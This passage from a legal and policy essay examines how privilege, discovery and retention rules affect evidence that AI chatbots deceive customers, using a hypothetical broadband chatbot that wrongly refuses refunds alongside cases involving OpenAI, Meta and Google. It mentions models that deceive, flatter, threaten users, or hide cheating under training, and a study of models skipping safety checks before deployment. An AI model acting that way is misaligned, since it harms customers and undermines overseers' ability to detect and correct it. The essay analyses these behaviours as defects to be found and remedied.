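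The prompts from before the suit also remained protected, but the publishers had to provide statistics on the results those prompts produced. Van Keulen reasoned that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic could "discover the denominator".

The number of attempts would matter just as much for refunds. If the customers' lawyer got four false refusals in ten attempts, the fault is probably common, but four in 4,000 would suggest a rare one. Under the *Concord* approach, the broadband company could probably learn that number. It would get the prompts that failed to produce a false refusal only if the customers put the investigation itself at issue, for example by having an investigator testify that the false refusals were easy to produce.

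The same principle would restrict the company. If its lawyers present a retest with one failure in 1,000 chats, the customers can ask how many other retests there were. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'*, advise companies to decide before testing whether they will ever use the results as evidence, and to be ready to prove the record is complete.

People who consult a chatbot without a lawyer's involvement get much less protection. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could see a fraud defendant's exchanges with an AI service. Inside Class Actions explains that the defendant had acted on his own initiative and that the service's terms did not promise confidentiality. It adds that a business version with confidential terms might have led to a different result. If a broadband manager asked an ordinary chatbot how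 to stop customers finding out about refunds, later sending the conversation to a lawyer could not make it privileged.

### OpenAI's deleted book data

A company can lose the privilege by relying on its lawyers' advice in its defence. If the broadband manager testifies that the lawyers said these customers were owed nothing, fairness requires the company to let the customers see that advice. Lawyers call this putting one's state of mind at issue. In the authors' class actions against OpenAI, the parties disputed whether a company also loses the privilege by simply denying a guilty state of mind.

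Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, sets out the history. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis, or LibGen. OpenAI made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, and used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both in mid-2022, before any of the authors had sued. Its account of the reasons then changed several times:

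- In March and April 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them.
- In January 2025, an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's outside counsel then stopped him from answering further questions about it.
- That spring, OpenAI argued that the reasons were privileged but told the court it would not block questions about non-use.
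- In June, it withdrew the two 2024 documents and replaced them with versions that did not give non-use as a reason.
- In July, it told the authors that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

On 1 October 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce Slack messages and emails about the deletion and other subjects. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she found most of the requested documents were not legal advice. She put off ruling on the communications with lawyers.

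On 24 November, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications that discussed the reasons for the deletion or mentioned LibGen. The messages were "likely probative of willfulness", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). A copyright owner can receive up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, while a defendant who proves it infringed innocently may owe as little as $200.

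Wang gave three grounds for the waiver. OpenAI had disclosed one of the reasons it claimed were privileged, it had made "a moving target" of its privilege claims, and by denying willful infringement it had in effect argued good faith. "A jury is entitled to know the basis for OpenAI's purported good faith," she wrote, as quoted in Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

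Judge Stein heard OpenAI's objection in January 2026 and told the company that its wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February he set Wang's order aside and rejected all three grounds. He found that disclosing non-use could not waive privilege, because that fact revealed no legal advice. OpenAI had expressed itself badly and had wrongly stopped its witness from answering a question about non-privileged facts, but it had consistently claimed privilege over the legal advice.

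Stein distinguished between denying willfulness, which the authors have to prove, and claiming a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful. Only the second argument opens a defendant's legal advice to inspection, and OpenAI had promised not to make it. The company can still argue from other facts that it did not infringe willfully, but it risks losing the privilege if it has employees testify that they thought their conduct was legal.

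Stein's distinction seems right, because under Wang's approach almost any company accused of fraud would have to choose between admitting the accusation and revealing its legal advice. Stein's rule still disadvantages OpenAI, which has given up a defence that many juries would want to hear.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* quotes the law professor Rebecca Roiphe asking why OpenAI was fighting so hard if the messages confirmed its innocuous explanation. The question is fair, but the messages might contain damaging remarks about other matters even if the explanation was true. The deletion is also ambiguous. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) points out that another judge had criticised Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently, so a company could face trouble for keeping or deleting such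 books. OpenAI later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors, who contend that these versions are incomplete.

In the refund case, the broadband manager's most likely defence would be factual. The manager could testify that they believed the chatbot's refund answers because the engineers' tests were good, without mentioning any lawyer. The company would face a harder choice if it claimed that it honestly read "unused service" as covering only equipment. Under the *SuperValu* test, that defence depends on what the company actually believed, and if the belief came from its lawyers, the company would probably have to reveal their advice to use the defence.

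### Lawyers' advice about Meta's research

The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege from communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. The party invoking it usually needs to show probable cause, which is much less than proof, and the judge often reads the disputed messages privately before deciding.

Advice about past wrongdoing stays privileged. The crime-fraud exception failed against OpenAI partly because any discussion of the deletion came years after the alleged piracy. A live chatbot is different because it may deceive new customers every day. The privilege applies if the broadband manager asks a lawyer whether last month's false refusals were illegal, but probably not if the manager asks for help wording the refusals so that customers won't question them.

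The most disputed recent use of the exception is in the District of Columbia's consumer-protection suit against Meta over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four documents and then tried to take them back. They were conversations between its researchers, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, about advice from Meta's lawyers. By then Meta was already facing related lawsuits in a federal court in California.

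In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Williams describes what the researchers wrote in four documents. Two concern advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. A third concerns efforts to block or redesign research, and the fourth concerns a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw. The lawyers had used words such as "remove", "block" and "limit".

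In October 2025, Judge Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived the privilege. A senior Meta executive had denied in a 2021 interview that the company buried unwelcome research, but he had not disclosed any legal advice. Williams ruled that the crime-fraud exception applied anyway. She read the exception as covering other serious misconduct against the legal system, and found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed advice meant to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

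Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. According to U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram, LLC* (2026), a brief from two business groups supporting Meta, her second order added that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. The groups reply that a message can be evidence of a fraud without furthering it. Their objection is strong because honest legal advice about a fraud would usually be evidence of it too.

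Two California courts considered the same four documents that month and found them privileged. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that the federal court agreed with an important part of Williams's reasoning, that advice to destroy evidence would lose protection. But Meta had kept the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so nothing was lost. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions and left open the possibility of reconsidering if they did not exist. The state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise on the direction and wording of research if nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

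Meta also asked the District of Columbia's highest court to overturn Williams's orders, but the court refused on 16 July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. Williams's orders stand, but the refusal does not mean the court agreed with her view of the exception.

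The California approach works reasonably well for the refund chatbot. Suppose a tester writes "the chatbot lies about refunds", and a lawyer has this changed to "refund answers vary". The lawyer may have a good reason, because the tester could not know whether the model was lying. Under the California rulings, the customers would get both versions but not the lawyer's message. They could show the jury what the company knew before the edit, but they might have to guess why the wording changed.

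This approach works less well if the edit determines what an executive learns. During a federal trial in August 2026, several states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before its chief executive saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that he seemed surprised. If he didn't know about the removal, it is evidence that he lacked actual knowledge of the data. If he had asked lawyers to filter out bad news, the removal could be evidence of willful blindness. The message containing his request would then matter more than either version of the slides.

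### Candid testing and concealed knowledge

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that companies obey the law more often when they can discuss possible violations privately. On this view, a manager who fears that a jury could hear about every conversation may never ask a lawyer whether the chatbot's refund answers are illegal. They quote the Supreme Court's warning in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". Lawyers also correct real errors in drafts, such as an employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion.

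That is a good argument for protecting the conversation with the lawyer, but a weaker one for protecting the test, because a company needs to know whether its chatbot works even if nobody sues. Seeking privilege also gives the company a reason to limit who sees the results, which makes the test less useful. The more widely it shares a red-team report with engineers, the more the report resembles Capital One's and the weaker the privilege claim becomes. But if the report stays with the lawyers, the engineers may never fix the chatbot's refund answers.

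Critics reply that the privilege hides what a company knew. The customers can still, in principle, learn much of it by demanding ordinary test logs, questioning witnesses about facts and perhaps repeating the tests. But if a privileged message is the only record that the manager read about the failures before the launch, the customers must rely on the manager's memory and honesty. The privilege therefore weakens a fraud claim more than a consumer claim based only on the false refusal.

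Companies can also claim privilege over far more than the law protects. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, in the federal litigation over teenagers and social media, Meta removed more than 73,841 documents from its privilege lists months after the main evidence-gathering period closed. A judge later told the company to review its claims over another 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

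The hats prove little, and some wrong claims are inevitable in a case with so many documents. The delay is more serious, because a claimant who gets a test report after questioning the witnesses may have no chance to ask them who read it. A judge can reduce the problem by requiring the company to list each withheld test with its date, author and recipients. For the refund chatbot, the list could show that the manager received a report on refunds before the launch, even if the report stayed secret.

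## Whether the threat of liability makes firms keep fewer records

A company that expects to hand over its test results to an opponent in a lawsuit may prefer not to have them. Rules that let claimants obtain records could therefore leave companies with fewer records, and fewer people inside a company would learn that its chatbot deceives customers.

The broadband company could reduce the evidence against it in four ways:

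| Response | Refund example | What a claimant could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | Launches without asking the chatbot about refunds | The missing test, which may show carelessness but not knowledge |
| Testing without writing it down | Testers describe the false refusals to the manager in a meeting | The memories of the people in the room |
| Routing results through lawyers | A law firm commissions the test and receives the report | The underlying facts, and the report if the privilege claim fails |
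| Deleting early | Software erases test logs and staff messages after a week | Stray copies, and evidence of the deletion |

For customers, not testing is usually the worst of these. A company that tests and writes nothing down can still repair the chatbot.

### The incentive to stay ignorant

The argument that liability discourages testing depends on claimants being able to get the results, which they often can in American litigation. Mukherjee and Chang call the risk scores that safety systems generate "discoverable technical artifacts" and compare AI logs to the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted in product cases.

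The argument also holds only if a company pays more for a defect it knew about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California case about the Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and Ford sold the car anyway. Richard Grimshaw, a teenager who suffered severe burns, received about $2.5 million in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages.

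The threat of liability gives a company reason to keep fewer records only if the law also treats ignorance of a defect more leniently than knowledge of it. It often does, because willful blindness counts as knowledge only if the company already thought the defect highly probable. A company that thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a defect can decline to investigate without being willfully blind, though it may still be negligent or reckless.

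Even if all of this is true, a company has little reason to avoid a test when it can cheaply repair whatever the test finds. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of a serious defect. The company will pay $50 million in damages if it doesn't know about the defect, and $150 million if it knows and does nothing. A test that always finds the defect costs $1 million. These are the average costs, in millions of dollars:

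| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.2 × 50 | 10 |
| Test, with a $5 million fix | 1 + 0.2 × 5 | 2 |
| Test, where the only fix is a $60 million withdrawal | 1 + 0.2 × 60 | 13 |

With these invented figures, testing saves the company money if the fix costs less than $45 million, but above that, not testing is cheaper.

The higher damages for a known defect discourage a company from testing its chatbot, but they also make a company that finds the defect withdraw the chatbot, because withdrawal costs $60 million and damages would be $150 million. If damages were $50 million either way, the company would leave a defective chatbot running, and testing would cost $11 million on average. The company would then have little reason to avoid testing, but testing would do little to protect customers.

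An extra penalty for harm from an untested defect could remove the advantage of not testing. If the penalty is P million dollars, not testing costs 0.2 × (50 + P) million dollars, which exceeds $13 million once P is above 15. The penalty would be worthwhile only if the defect does enough harm. If $50 million would fully compensate every customer, a $60 million withdrawal costs more than it saves. But many people who lose $60 over a refund never make a claim, so the damages a company pays can be far less than the harm.

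A company may not know how expensive a repair will be until it has found the defect. Suppose half of all defects need a $5 million fix and half need the $60 million withdrawal. Testing with full records then costs $7.5 million on average, which is less than the cost of not testing. But suppose the company keeps no records and claimants can prove what it knew only 5% of the time. It can then fix the cheap defects and leave the expensive ones in place at an average cost of $7 million, which makes testing without records more tempting than not testing.

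### Whether deception is hard to fix

Some deception is easy to fix. The broadband company can answer refund questions with text that its billing team has checked, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days. A general tendency to mislead people is harder to remove. Prompts that forbid lying often fail, and training against visible signs of cheating can hide the cheating without stopping it. A developer that finds such a tendency late may have to retrain the model or delay its launch.

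Lost income is also part of the cost of a fix. If the refund chatbot wrongly denies 20,000 customers a month a $60 refund, correcting it costs the company $1.2 million a month. A company has much less reason to look for profitable deception than for a fault such as crashing, which earns it nothing extra. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore probably weak for an isolated false statement and strong for deception that is widespread in a model's behaviour or makes money.

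### Choosing not to know

People sometimes refuse free information that would make selfishness harder to excuse. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), participants could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew their own payments but not the stranger's, which were equally likely to match the first version or to make the $6 option better for both. They could click a button to find out, but 44% didn't. When the hidden payments matched the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

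The experiment shows that people can prefer ignorance even when nobody can sue them. The result applies only loosely to companies, because the participants decided alone, over a few dollars, with no engineers or customers pressing them to click the button.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four AI models a comparable choice of whether to check safety evidence before deploying a system. When checking lost them no points and carried no obligation, they always checked. Telling them that they would have to remedy any problem had little effect, with the lowest rate being 86%, for OpenAI's o3. Adding a possible delay or cancellation reduced o3's rate to 40%. Deducting 60 points for checking, when a successful deployment earned 100, had a larger effect, reducing the four models' rates to between 18% and 72%.

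Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because models had already proved sensitive to how the evidence was presented, so these rates aren't typical. They are also weak evidence about companies, but they fit the arithmetic above, in which a duty to repair matters little unless the repair is expensive. The rates could be more directly relevant if companies let AI agents decide which tests to run.

Cybersecurity provides better evidence about companies, which test their own defences knowing that customers may sue after a break-in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. Most of those who discussed testing before a break-in thought that fear of disclosure deterred it more in theory than in practice, because preventing an attack was worth much more than keeping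 a report out of court. Some lawyers disagreed. Others allowed the tests but softened the results, and one told the testers to leave an assessment full of red warnings in draft.

This applies well to chatbot defects that hurt the chatbot's owner, but less well to deception that profits the owner, since a company gains nothing from a break-in.

### Fewer reports and softer words

The effect on records was much clearer after a security breach. Schwarcz and colleagues found that none of the 23 lawyers they interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

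The timing suggests that court rulings contributed. Before a judge ordered Capital One to hand over its report in 2020, one lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases. Afterwards, the same lawyer went without them in at least 75%. Daniel Woods, a co-author of the study, told the technology news site The Stack that such extreme caution was much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over break-ins matter less. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but one would expect such a difference if liability were the cause.

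Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good than when it had been terrible or a lawsuit was likely, so the missing reports were not a random selection. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. One explained that a client might carry out three of nine written recommendations and then suffer another attack that one of the other six would have prevented.

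This secrecy hurt the companies. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that spoken advice was lost when staff left, and that technical teams found it harder to get money for repairs without a report to show their managers. Many lawyers, however, thought a spoken briefing was enough.

The interviews show what practitioners said they did, and the study didn't include companies' in-house lawyers. For AI, the closest parallel is an investigation after a chatbot has deceived customers. The broadband company might test its chatbot before launch as usual, but have no written explanation of why the chatbot later refused 20,000 refunds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, says there is no reason to expect AI to escape the problems found in cybersecurity, though this is a prediction by analogy.

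In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, a fault that a compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. The US road-safety regulator published a GM training presentation from 2008 that listed 69 words and phrases for staff to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "rolling sarcophagus", but others were ordinary words for discussing vehicle safety, including "defect", "problem" and "safety" itself. Engineers could write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

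Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Neither practice explains the whole delay, because engineers had also misunderstood how the switch affected the airbags and had classified the stalling as a matter of customer convenience.

An AI company could easily adopt a list like GM's, because softer wording takes no extra work and doesn't interfere with testing. Staff could write "gives inconsistent answers" instead of "lies". A claimant who searches for "deceptive" may then miss the document, and a manager who reads "inconsistent" may honestly not see the danger.

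### Google's disappearing chats

Google is the best-documented example of a technology company avoiding written evidence. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025), a critic's collection of court material, traces the practice to a 2008 memo by Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer. Walker warned employees about writing things that opponents could use in court and announced that Google would keep certain chats for a shorter time.

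Google's software deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours by default, even when employees had a duty to preserve evidence. Google told employees in training material that chat was "better than email" because the company did not retain it in the same way. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, once asked colleagues to turn off the history in a group chat. According to Legal Dive, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google "fell strikingly short" of its duty to preserve chats.

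Another judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist in internet search. The evidence lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in earlier monopoly cases, and he wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports that he imposed no sanction because he could find Google liable without assuming that the deleted chats would have hurt it.

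Google employees also used lawyers to make ordinary messages look privileged. In *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Edelman quotes a court's account that Pichai admitted marking emails as privileged to show that they were confidential, without seeking legal advice. Edelman also notes that in one case Google later lowered the privilege status of more than 40,000 documents.

Google develops AI models, so its example is closer to AI than GM's. But these disputes were about competition, and the missing records were chats, not test results. Engineers can run a product without last month's chats much more easily than without its evaluation logs. Losing the chats still matters in a fraud case, because they often show who read a test result and what that person decided. If the broadband company kept all its logs and deleted all its chats, the customers could prove that the chatbot had failed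 the refund test but might not be able to prove that the manager knew.

### Evidence from AI companies

There is little direct evidence that AI companies test less or keep fewer records because they fear liability. Casper and colleagues argue that developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress documentation of dangers unless the law requires them to produce it. The paper supports this with *Grimshaw* and with published legal advice, which warns that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later implicate the company. Both show why a company might avoid writing things down, but not that any AI company has done so.

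The court in *Grimshaw* found that Ford could have made the fuel tank much safer for about $15 a car. This suggests that Ford's mistake was to leave the defect in place after testing for it. A company misreads the case if it takes it as a warning against emails, at least when the defect is cheap to fix.

Companies can also have reasons other than liability for keeping quiet. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China and attribute many weaknesses in the work to resistance and inertia within organisations. Drawing on earlier research, they name reputational risk as a reason to withhold results. Because all the participants were recruited in China, the study is a poor test of the effect of American discovery, but it suggests that a thin red-team report may result from indifference rather than legal strategy. Microsoft published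 no report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and Casper and colleagues attribute the lack of a report to public relations.

Sharing records with outside assessors creates a more specific legal risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once shared, which could make developers reluctant to provide them. They add that voluntary assessments could expose careful companies to legal risks that others avoid by refusing to take part. But the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent assessors access similar to that of employees. This is some evidence that the deterrent isn't strong, though promising access is easier than providing it. A developer could also negotiate an exit clause that lets it block publication of the findings.

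The known disputes about AI companies' records don't show whether the threat of liability makes firms keep fewer of them. Florida alleges that OpenAI shortened its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch before Google. OpenAI's reasons for deleting its pirated book data remain privileged, and the ruling on lawyers' advice about Meta's research concerned teenagers' use of social media. No publicly documented case appears to show an AI developer cancelling a deception test, or destroying its results, because of legal fears. That is only weak reassurance, since a company that avoided creating records would leave little evidence of having done so.

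### Reasons to keep the records

Engineers need test records to know which version of a model failed, on which question and under which settings, and to tell whether a change has helped. In the calculation above, testing without records saved the company $0.5 million on average. That saving disappears if working from memory raises the cost of the easy fix from $5 million to more than $10 million. Developers also use many of the same logs to train the next model, so it would be expensive to stop keeping them.

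Records can also clear a company. OpenAI defeated Mark Walters's defamation claim partly with unrebutted evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, while Air Canada could not show the tribunal how it had checked its chatbot. This benefit can change whether a company decides to test. In the $60 million withdrawal example, testing cost $3 million more than not testing, but 80% of the chatbots had no defect. If a clean test record saved their owners more than $3.75 million each in legal costs and settlements, testing would be cheaper (0.8 × 3.75 = 3).

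*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further, arguing from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers. This is plausible for developers with good results, but transparency offers little to one that has found an expensive defect. In cybersecurity, the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed clearly thought that written reports increased their clients' exposure to liability. Both views can be correct, because careful companies gain from records that would hurt careless ones, so we would expect careless companies to keep fewer.

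Privacy law gives companies a legitimate reason to delete some records. EU data protection rules bar companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and some American states are moving in the same direction. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that lawyers think OpenAI might have avoided its dispute over users' chats by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. But users don't always want the shortest possible retention period, because they also benefit when a chatbot can remember earlier conversations.

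The privacy argument is much stronger for some records than for others. Customers' chats contain names, account details and sometimes medical or financial problems, while a system prompt, a reward setting or a count of false refusals usually contains nothing personal. The broadband company could delete its chats after 90 days and still keep a table showing how often the chatbot refused valid claims, which version did so and who received the figures. If it deleted the table and kept the chats for marketing, privacy would not explain the choice.

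## Retention duties, penalties for missing records and protection for testing

Courts and legislatures can counter the incentive to keep fewer records in three main ways. They can penalise a company for losing evidence, require it to keep certain records, or protect it when it tests its own products. For the broadband company, a penalty makes it riskier to delete the logs in which its chatbot denied valid refunds. A duty to record stops the company from testing the chatbot without keeping a record, and protection makes running the test less risky.

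### When a company must stop deleting

An American company can generally delete its own files until it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit where they would be relevant. The American Association for Justice, an organisation of plaintiffs' lawyers, notes that the federal rule on lost electronic data does not apply to data lost before then. A letter from a customer's lawyer would normally start the duty to preserve files. One complaint about a $60 refund probably wouldn't, but several hundred similar complaints might.

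Under that rule, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge works through these questions:

1. Should the company have preserved the data for a lawsuit that had begun or that it could foresee?
2. Did the data disappear because the company failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the data or replace them from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the company from relying on the logs that survive.
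5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then can the judge presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against the company.

The judge can act under the rule only if the answers to the first three questions are yes. The fifth answer is usually the hardest to prove. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article written shortly before the rule's current version took effect, lists five federal appeals courts that had sometimes let juries assume lost records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, even when the loss was merely negligent. According to the drafters' note, which e-Discovery Team reprints, they changed this partly because companies were spending too much on preservation for fear of severe sanctions.

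The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) shows how demanding the intent requirement is. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using excessive force, including by firing a taser. One officer testified that he had fired the taser twice and that the video of the first firing "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she had heard another officer, holding a USB drive, say that the drive showed everything the police did and nothing that Hoffer did. The trial judge still refused to tell the jury that it could hold the missing video against the police. The appeals court agreed, ruling that losing the video negligently, or even knowingly, is not enough. Hoffer had to show that an intent to deprive him of the video was more likely than not.

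An engineer at the broadband company therefore meets the standard if he lets the chat logs be deleted so that customers can't use them, but not if he knows they will be deleted on Friday and forgets to stop it. The ruling leaves paper records under the Second Circuit's older and stricter standard, so losing a tester's handwritten notes could have worse consequences than losing a million chats.

Rule 37(e) also doesn't cover records that never existed, because it applies only to lost records. Hoffer failed partly because the trial judge saw no clear evidence that the taser had recorded a first video. The rule doesn't apply if the broadband company never tests refund answers, or discusses the failures only in a meeting without minutes. It also doesn't apply if the software erases test logs after a week and nobody foresees a lawsuit until the second week.

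Even where the rule applies, a presumption alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a test log would raise the damages from $50 million to $150 million, and if the company deletes it, there is a 40% chance that the judge finds intent. If the jury then presumes the log was unfavorable and awards the same $150 million, deletion costs $90 million on average (0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50), compared with $150 million for keeping the log. A finding of intent would have to cost the company $300 million to remove the advantage. Real companies also risk more than the presumption, because a judge can enter judgment against them instead, and deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

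### The order to keep deleted chats

Judges can also order a company to stop deleting records. The best-known such order against an AI company came in the news publishers' copyright litigation against OpenAI, which normally removed chats within about 30 days after users deleted them.

At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang imagined someone who had used ChatGPT to read New York Times articles without paying, then heard that the newspaper was suing OpenAI and asked the company to delete the chats. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI replied that it already had tens of billions of other conversations, but she refused to reconsider because the company had not shown that the deleted ones were similar. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June, District Judge Stein called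 it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

Most of the people affected had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI argued in a brief that the publishers wanted it to disregard users' decisions about which conversations to delete. The objection was fair, because someone who had deleted a chat about an illness would not have expected OpenAI to keep it.

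The two sides eventually agreed to end the duty, and the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e). In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that the Times was still demanding user data from April to September.

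In their July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence began when the Times sued in December 2023. They allege that OpenAI later destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all the logs from its service for software developers, and that some deletion continued after Wang's order. They want the judge to tell the jury about the deletions. To show intent, they cite OpenAI's disputed claim that it had no tool for searching its logs for their articles. OpenAI accused them of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Bloomberg Law reports that Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions in March. No ruling on the July motion appears to be public.

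Routine deletion at users' request has an obvious innocent explanation, so the deletions alone are weak evidence of intent. If the publishers can prove that OpenAI misled the court about the search tools, that would be much stronger evidence. It would also mean that the conflict with privacy was partly avoidable, because the publishers had suggested that OpenAI search each month's logs for their articles and delete the rest, which would have included nearly all the private conversations.

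The broadband company could do something similar by keeping the chats that mention refunds or cancellation and removing the customers' names. Wang's worry also applies less to deception, because misled customers, unlike users who have copied articles, have no reason to erase the evidence. The chats customers don't delete would therefore probably give a fair picture of how often the chatbot lied.

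### What the new laws require companies to keep

A statute can require a company to create a record as well as keep it, before anyone threatens to sue. These are the main current rules:

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Technical documentation, including test reports | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
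| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Up-to-date documentation of training, testing and results | The Act sets no general period |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Earlier versions of that documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The full text of anything they redact from required publications | Five years |
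| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Much the same as in California | Apparently five years |

The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice.

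New York's legislature first passed a stronger rule that would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep the results for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach instead. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), it will require a published safety framework, a report on each new model and confidential risk summaries, usually every three months. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

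### Whether the laws would capture the useful records

A claimant in a deception case would most want the system prompt that was live on a particular day, the fine-tuning data and any test for deception. None of these laws reliably captures all three:

| Rule | Dated system prompt | Fine-tuning set | Deception test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design choices and relevant changes, but not necessarily every version | A description of its source, selection and labelling, not the files | Yes, if it is part of the system's testing |
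| EU code of practice | The developer's own prompt, for the most advanced models | A description | Yes, if it concerns a large-scale risk |
| California and New York | No | No | At most a summary, if it concerns catastrophic risk |

The EU Act requires the documentation for high-risk systems to state "what the system is designed to optimise for", and it has an equivalent requirement for general-purpose models. This may be the most useful requirement for proving intent. A lender whose chatbot helps decide who gets credit would have to disclose a goal like "maximise retention" to regulators who asked. Staff must also date and sign the test reports for high-risk systems, which helps show who knew of a failure and when.

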